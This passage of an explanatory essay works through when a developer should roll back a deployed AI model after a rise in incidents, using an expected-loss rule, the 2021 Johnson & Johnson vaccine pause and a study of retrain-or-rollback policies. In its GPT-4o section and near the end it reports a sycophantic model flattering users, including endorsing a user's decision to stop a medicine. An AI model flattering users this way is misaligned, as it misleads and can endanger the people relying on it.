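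A similar case followed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three separate changes. One was a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It came out with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so a developer going by timing alone would have suspected the new model. Engineers tested the prompt with lines removed one at a time and found that this line lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 percent for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Rolling everyone back to Opus 4.6 would have left the line in place. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

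## When a spike justifies a rollback

A p-value alone can't justify a rollback, because the decision also depends on how much harm the new version will do if it stays and on the downsides of going back. Some statistically significant rises are too harmless to act on, and the developer may need to act at once on a dangerous rise even if it isn't statistically significant.

The October 2026 update of GPT-6 Luna is an example of the first. Infobae reports that its score on OpenAI's test of mental-health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new version's standard error was about 0.97, and if the old version's was the same, the drop has a p-value of about 0.03. The p-value doesn't settle whether losing three points on a test outweighs the benefit of shorter and less flattering answers. The decision also depends on which version the developer would restore. Going back three weeks would have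 reduced factual errors, but going back to the August model would have increased them.

An increase that is not statistically significant can still justify a rollback. Suppose that a serious kind of incident happens once every five weeks on average, and one occurs in the first week after a release. The p-value is 0.18. Before the release, the developer estimated a 5 percent chance that the new version would raise the rate from 0.2 to 2 incidents a week. Exactly one incident in a week is 1.65 times as probable at the higher rate, so the chance is now 8 percent. If the higher rate would last ten weeks, the expected number of extra incidents was 0.05 × 1.8 × 10 = 0.9 before the release and is now 0.08 × 1.8 × 10 = 1.4. If doing without the new version is as bad as one such incident, the developer was narrowly right to release it but should now roll it back.

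### The expected-loss rule

Both examples use the same rule. The developer should roll back when

p × e × T × h > C,

where p is the probability that the release is the cause, e is the number of excess incidents a week, T is the expected number of further weeks, h is the harm per incident and C is the cost of the rollback. The harm and the cost must be in the same unit. The simplest unit is one ordinary incident, which makes h equal to 1.

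In the invented series, the CUSUM raises its alarm at the end of week 33. Suppose the developer's comparisons between versions so far give p = 0.5. The three high weeks average 9 incidents above the baseline, but weeks that set off an alarm tend to overstate the rise, so the developer assumes an excess of 6. Suppose also that a rollback does as much harm as 12 incidents.

A rollback would then prevent an expected 0.5 × 6 = 3 incidents for each further week the spike lasts. It must prevent 12 to be worthwhile, so it breaks even if the spike lasts four more weeks. With ten weeks left, a rollback would prevent 30 incidents on average and is clearly justified, but with one week left it would prevent only 3 and isn't.

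At the end of week 33, the invented spike had one high week left, with 6 extra incidents. A rollback then would have caused 12 incidents to prevent at most 6. That wouldn't have made it a bad decision, because nobody could have known in week 33 that the spike was nearly over.

Strictly, p is the probability that a rollback would remove the excess, because a release can cause a rise that a rollback won't fix.

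The downsides of a rollback, which are harder to estimate than they look, include the work of restoring the old version, the loss of improvements for users and the old version's own faults. If the model can take actions, many of their effects may also need to be undone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete recovery may need, including the earlier tool versions, a snapshot of the agent's stored memory and corrections to outside systems that the agent has changed. Some actions can't be reversed, and a rollback only prevents more of them.

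Some of the harm from a rollback grows with time. Suppose the old version's own faults do as much harm as one incident a week, on top of the fixed 12. If the old version stays in place for as long as the spike would have lasted, each week of rollback prevents a net 2 incidents instead of 3, so the spike would have to last six weeks rather than four for the rollback to break even. If the old version's faults do as much harm as 3 incidents a week, a spike of this size doesn't justify a rollback, however long it lasts.

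### How much longer the spike will last

T affects the result most and is the hardest number to estimate. It should count only the weeks until the spike would end without a rollback, whether because users lose interest or engineers repair the fault. If a repair will be ready in a week, T is at most 1.

The duration used in the estimate should also be how long the spike would last if the release were at fault. Suppose that a spike adds six incidents a week and there is a 50% chance that the release caused it. A fault in the release would last ten weeks, until the next release, while any other cause would fade after one. A rollback would prevent 60 incidents if the release is at fault and none otherwise, so the expected number prevented is 0.5 × 6 × 10 = 30. Using the overall average duration of 5.5 weeks would give only 0.5 × 6 × 5.5 = 16.5, because that average includes spikes that a rollback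 would not affect.

The developer can estimate how much longer a spike will last from its record of earlier faults. Suppose each high week has a one-in-four chance of being the last. Spikes then last four weeks on average, and a spike of any age has an average of three more weeks left. At 3 incidents a week, that makes 9 incidents, so the developer should leave the new version in place.

Now suppose that only half of faults are temporary like that and the other half last until the next release, ten weeks away. About 56 percent of the temporary ones reach a third week, and all of the lasting ones do, so by week 33 the chance of a lasting fault has risen from 50 to 64 percent. The expected duration is 0.36 × 3 + 0.64 × 10 = 7.5 weeks, and a rollback would prevent about 22 incidents. A rollback is worthwhile once the chance of a lasting fault exceeds one in seven, so it can be justified even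 when most spikes end within a few weeks.

If the developer has always rolled back quickly, though, past records don't show how long those faults would have lasted without a rollback. Counting them as short spikes would make T too low and discourage the rollbacks that kept them short.

### Waiting one more week

The developer could also wait a week and decide then. Suppose that engineers can find out for certain within a week whether the release is at fault, for example by running saved prompts through both versions, and that a fault would last ten weeks. Rolling back now does as much harm as 12 incidents. Waiting leads to 3 expected incidents and a 50% chance of a rollback, which adds the equivalent of 6 more. The total is 9, so waiting is better by 3 incidents.

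In general, waiting is better when

p × e < (1 − p) × C.

The left side is the expected harm of the extra week. The right side is the chance that the rollback would be pointless, multiplied by the loss it would cause. With e = 6 and C = 12, the two are equal at p = 2/3. If p is higher, the developer should roll back first and investigate afterward. At p = 1/2, shortening the investigation from a week to a day reduces the expected extra harm from 3 incidents to about 0.4. With a one-day investigation, waiting is better unless p is above about 0.93.

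Waiting another week only helps if it provides information that could change the decision, and one more weekly count usually provides too little. Week 34 had 16 incidents, which is 4.6 times as probable at a rate of 16 per week as at a rate of 10. A developer who waited for that count would have concluded that the spike was continuing, learned nothing about its cause, and perhaps rolled back just after it had ended.

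### Patches, restrictions and partial rollbacks

Suppose engineers can add a filter that blocks 60 percent of the excess incidents and whose downsides are equivalent to 2 incidents. Over four weeks, the filter prevents 7.2 expected incidents, for a net gain of 5.2, while a full rollback only breaks even. With the filter in place, 1.2 expected extra incidents a week remain, so a rollback would take ten weeks to break even instead of four. A filter against a viral prompt would also work when the release isn't at fault, so its p may be higher than the rollback's.

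Someone has to understand a fault well enough to patch it. The patch can also introduce another fault, as Anthropic found in the spring of 2026 when a new line in Claude's system prompt lowered the quality of its answers.

Rolling back half of all users gives half the benefit of a full rollback and about half the loss. Either a full rollback or none is therefore at least as good, except for what the developer learns by comparing the halves. The calculation changes if the harm is concentrated in a small group. Suppose 10 percent of users, perhaps teenagers, account for 80 percent of the excess incidents. If the loss is proportional to the number of users, restoring the old version for them loses the equivalent of 1.2 incidents and prevents 2.4 expected incidents a week, so the benefit matches the loss after half a week.

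### Rare and severe: the vaccine pause of April 2021

Severity enters the rule through h. If one incident is as bad as a hundred ordinary ones, a few such incidents can outweigh many ordinary complaints. Whether they justify stopping a useful product still depends on the other terms, and people can disagree widely about those, as a medical case with published figures shows.

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. More than 6.8 million doses had been given, and six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare clot in the veins of the brain together with a low platelet count. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, said the pause would let doctors prepare to recognize these clots. Heparin, the usual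 drug for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

The pause lasted until 23 April. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses by then, including three deaths. The rate had risen from 0.9 to 1.9 per million doses, partly because a wider definition now included three patients who had clots only in other places. Thirteen of the 15 patients were women under 50, among whom the rate was 7 per million doses.

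CDC modeled what would happen over six months if vaccination resumed at half its earlier pace:

| | Resume for all adults | Resume only from age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths prevented | 586–1,435 | 54–257 |
| Intensive-care admissions prevented | 928–2,236 | 295–799 |
| Clotting cases expected | 26 | 2 |

CDC's advisory committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about clots. The four dissenters wanted stronger language for younger women. In this model, an age limit would have avoided 24 clotting cases but caused 532 to 1,178 additional Covid deaths. The death estimate is that high partly because it includes people whom the vaccinated would otherwise have infected. For a woman under 50 considering only her own risk, the benefit was much smaller. A million doses in that group would prevent about six Covid deaths and cause about seven clotting cases.

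The main argument against the pause is that it led to far more deaths than it could have prevented. Gruber (2021) scaled similar CDC figures down to ten days and estimated that ending the pause ten days earlier would have saved 33 to 75 lives and caused one or two clotting cases. If one case in five is fatal, as among the first 15, the vaccine would have had to cause at least 80 times as many clotting cases as estimated for the pause to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Gruber's estimate treats every missed dose as lost, although some people will have taken another vaccine or come back later, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse the conclusion.

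The argument for the pause is that nobody knew on 13 April how small the risk was. Symptoms had taken 6 to 13 days to appear, so many recent recipients might still have become ill, and doctors who didn't know about the condition might have missed cases or given heparin. The Nation's *The FDA Did the Right Thing in Pausing the J&J Vaccine* added that public trust would suffer more if more people died while regulators did nothing. It also argued that it was too early to limit the vaccine to men, because researchers hadn't yet sorted through the evidence.

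These are better reasons for a pause of a few days than for a ten-day pause. CDC sent doctors advice on diagnosis and treatment on the first day, so the pause was no longer needed to warn them after that. Persad and Parker (2021), in *Extending the Johnson & Johnson Vaccine Pause for a Week*, objected when the committee met on 14 April and adjourned without a recommendation, leaving 10 million doses in refrigerators. *COVID-19 Vaccine Blood Clots* (2021) favored continuing to vaccinate while telling people about the clots, as a middle course between secrecy and a pause.

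Both sides also appealed to trust, and the evidence on it is mixed. According to MacNeil and colleagues, the share of people willing to take this vaccine fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent by 19 April. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed attitudes to Covid vaccines in general. Among unvaccinated people, the hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. They concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. However, the survey had no comparison group, and the hesitant share rises anyway as willing people get vaccinated and leave the unvaccinated group.

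*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared countries that paused the vaccine in March 2021 with countries that didn't. It found no significant difference in overall vaccination, although people moved away from the paused vaccine. So the pause seems to have damaged trust mostly in that vaccine.

On these figures, the first days of the pause are defensible and the extension looks like a mistake. A developer of AI models usually has an easier decision, because users get the previous version back instead of nothing. If a new version gives dangerous medical advice and the old one is nearly as useful, C is small and a few severe cases are enough to justify a rollback. If the new version also fixed a dangerous fault in the old one, a rollback would restore that fault, and the developer's position is closer to CDC's.

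### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has not described making a calculation of this kind for its April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o. Before releasing the update, the company ran A/B tests, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The results were favorable, as were most of the offline evaluations, but some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

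OpenAI was able to use both a patch and a rollback. On Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt, which reduced the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback. The rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI cites two days of monitoring "early usage and internal signals", including user feedback, as evidence for its decision to roll back. It gives no incident count, baseline or threshold and describes no formal test on incident counts, so readers can't tell from its account whether such a test would have raised an alarm sooner, or at all.

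Under the expected-loss rule, the rollback still seems right. The previous version had been in use days before, so restoring it had little downside. The flattery was a recognizable change in the answers, so p was high even without a count of incidents. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault that seriously affected only one user in 100,000 would have reached 5,000 people a week.

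The favorable A/B tests would have misled anyone who applied the rule mechanically. The downside of a rollback includes the benefits that users lose, and a developer might well measure those benefits by thumbs-up ratings. A sycophantic model gets good ratings *because* it is sycophantic, so the fault itself would have made the rollback look harmful to users. OpenAI believes that an added training signal based on such ratings helped cause the problem. It has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative warnings, even when the A/B tests look good.

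### Retrain, alert or roll back

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, published in November, tested a formal policy for choosing between responses. Their models classify data that arrive in a long stream, such as flight records or insect-sensor readings, and become less accurate as the world changes. The policy, called RAR, works in four steps:

1. A detector watches the error rate and flags a change.
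2. The policy retrains the model if enough recent data have correct labels and accuracy has fallen far enough. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the current model.
3. A retrained model first handles 20 percent of the stream, until 300 of its predictions have labels, and then all of it for another 600. The old model stays ready throughout this two-stage canary.
4. The policy rolls back if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, if the incoming data look corrupted, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer.

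Each wrong prediction carries a penalty of one unit. The penalty for retraining is a multiple of that, which the researchers varied. A rollback carries a fifth of the retraining penalty, and an alert carries a twentieth. The score is the number of correct predictions minus the penalties for the actions.

The researchers expected RAR to do about as well as simpler policies or better everywhere, and much better when retraining was expensive, labels were scarce or data were corrupted. They tested it on 13 streams, eight real and five made by inserting changes or corruption into real data, and the hypothesis failed. When the score penalized retraining no more than one wrong prediction, a policy that retrained on a fixed schedule or at every detector alarm scored best on every stream, with a tie on one stream where nothing changed.

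RAR beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and doing nothing, all at once, on four streams, and only within certain ranges of cost:

| Stream | Cost of retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corrupted data and then an abrupt change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with a gradual change added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with an abrupt change added | 237 to 961 |

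Below these ranges, it was better to retrain more freely. Above them, it was better to do nothing.

Removing the canary raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams when each retraining counted against the score as much as one wrong prediction. This also removed rollbacks, because RAR only rolls back during the canary. The canary had rejected many retrained models that would have been improvements. On the two forest-cover streams, the policy retrained about 60 times with the canary and 99 times without it, and the extra retraining was worthwhile. Sadeghian and colleagues note that the result could reverse if each retraining counted much more heavily against the score.

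Speed mattered too. A full cycle of detecting a change, waiting for labels, retraining and passing the canary took about 6,400 predictions. On three streams the changes were far enough apart for a full cycle, and RAR clearly beat alarm-triggered retraining on two of them at the low cost setting. On four others the changes were too close together for a full cycle, and RAR clearly won on none of them. Seven streams are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the point about T, that a response uses resources for little benefit if it takes longer than the problem lasts.

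The study measures prediction errors, not safety incidents. It treats every error as equally bad and assumes the correct answer eventually becomes known, but incident reports vary in severity and can't always be verified. It also doesn't test rolling back a fully deployed model, because a model can't trigger a rollback once it has passed the canary. The study's result against canaries is therefore a poor reason for a chatbot developer to drop them, especially since it came from data streams where replacing the model usually helped. Canaries mostly cause delay if new versions are usually safer than old ones, but they are much more useful if new versions sometimes contain severe faults.

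### Triggers fixed in advance or case-by-case judgment

A developer can make the expected-loss rule automatic by choosing e, T, h and C before the release, then rolling back once p exceeds C / (e × T × h). With an excess of e = 6, T = 10 weeks, ordinary severity (h = 1) and C = 12, the threshold for p is 20 percent. If the incidents are ten times as harmful, the threshold is 2 percent.

The best argument for such a trigger is that people set it before they have a launch to defend. After a release, staff have announced the new version, users like parts of it, and someone can nearly always find an innocent explanation for another bad week. OpenAI's choice before the GPT-4o release shows how easily favorable numbers can outweigh a warning that is hard to quantify. An automatic trigger also works overnight, without waiting for staff to respond.

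A trigger can respond only to what its designers thought to measure. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so no trigger based on its tests would have caught the problem, and a trigger based on user ratings might have led the company to keep the update. Borrowing another team's settings is also risky. When Sadeghian and colleagues changed RAR's settings one at a time, 10 of the 21 changes they could compare improved results on one group of streams and worsened them on the other.

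A trigger also needs a rule for when to stop. In a follow-up experiment, a fixed waiting period after a rollback kept the policy locked when a real change arrived, in all 30 runs. A version that ended the wait once the data were clean again had unlocked in time in all 30. (The researchers built that data stream to show the difference, after an earlier one had failed to.)

Human judgment can draw on evidence that the counts leave out. Infobae describes a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine. One such report barely changes a weekly total, but a person reading it can see at once that it matters. Sadeghian and colleagues, whose own policy is automatic, recommend keeping a human in the escalation path in fields such as healthcare and credit, where an automatic rollback could silently restore a model that was replaced because of its known faults.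 Brookings' *The Johnson and Johnson vaccine pause and the challenge of risk assessment* argues more broadly that officials should use data but that no calculation should have a "veto" over their decisions, because the acceptable level of risk is a political choice.

But the same commentary describes how judgment can fail, arguing that the agencies should have weighed the risk that people who heard about the pause would refuse vaccination and become infected. An expert who acts "out of an abundance of caution" can easily consider the harm of acting too late but overlook the harm of stopping something useful. Judgment can also be slow, as when the vaccine committee adjourned for nine days. Its record is hard to assess because people usually evaluate such decisions already knowing the outcome, as the researchers did when they picked out turning points in public data on autonomous vehicles.

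An alarm can automatically stop a rollout halfway or move a random tenth of users back to the old version, because these steps cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. They also give the developer the comparison between versions needed to estimate p. A full rollback is more disruptive, so a named person should decide on it within a fixed time, perhaps a day, after writing down an estimate for each term of the rule. Colleagues can then debate specific estimates, such as whether T is two weeks or ten, instead of who is being too cautious. If nobody decides in time and the incidents are severe, the rollback should go ahead by default.

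That default is safe only if the rollback works. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends treating a rollback as a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt. Rehearsing the rollback before the release would also let engineers measure how much of their time it takes, so at least that part of C would no longer be a guess.
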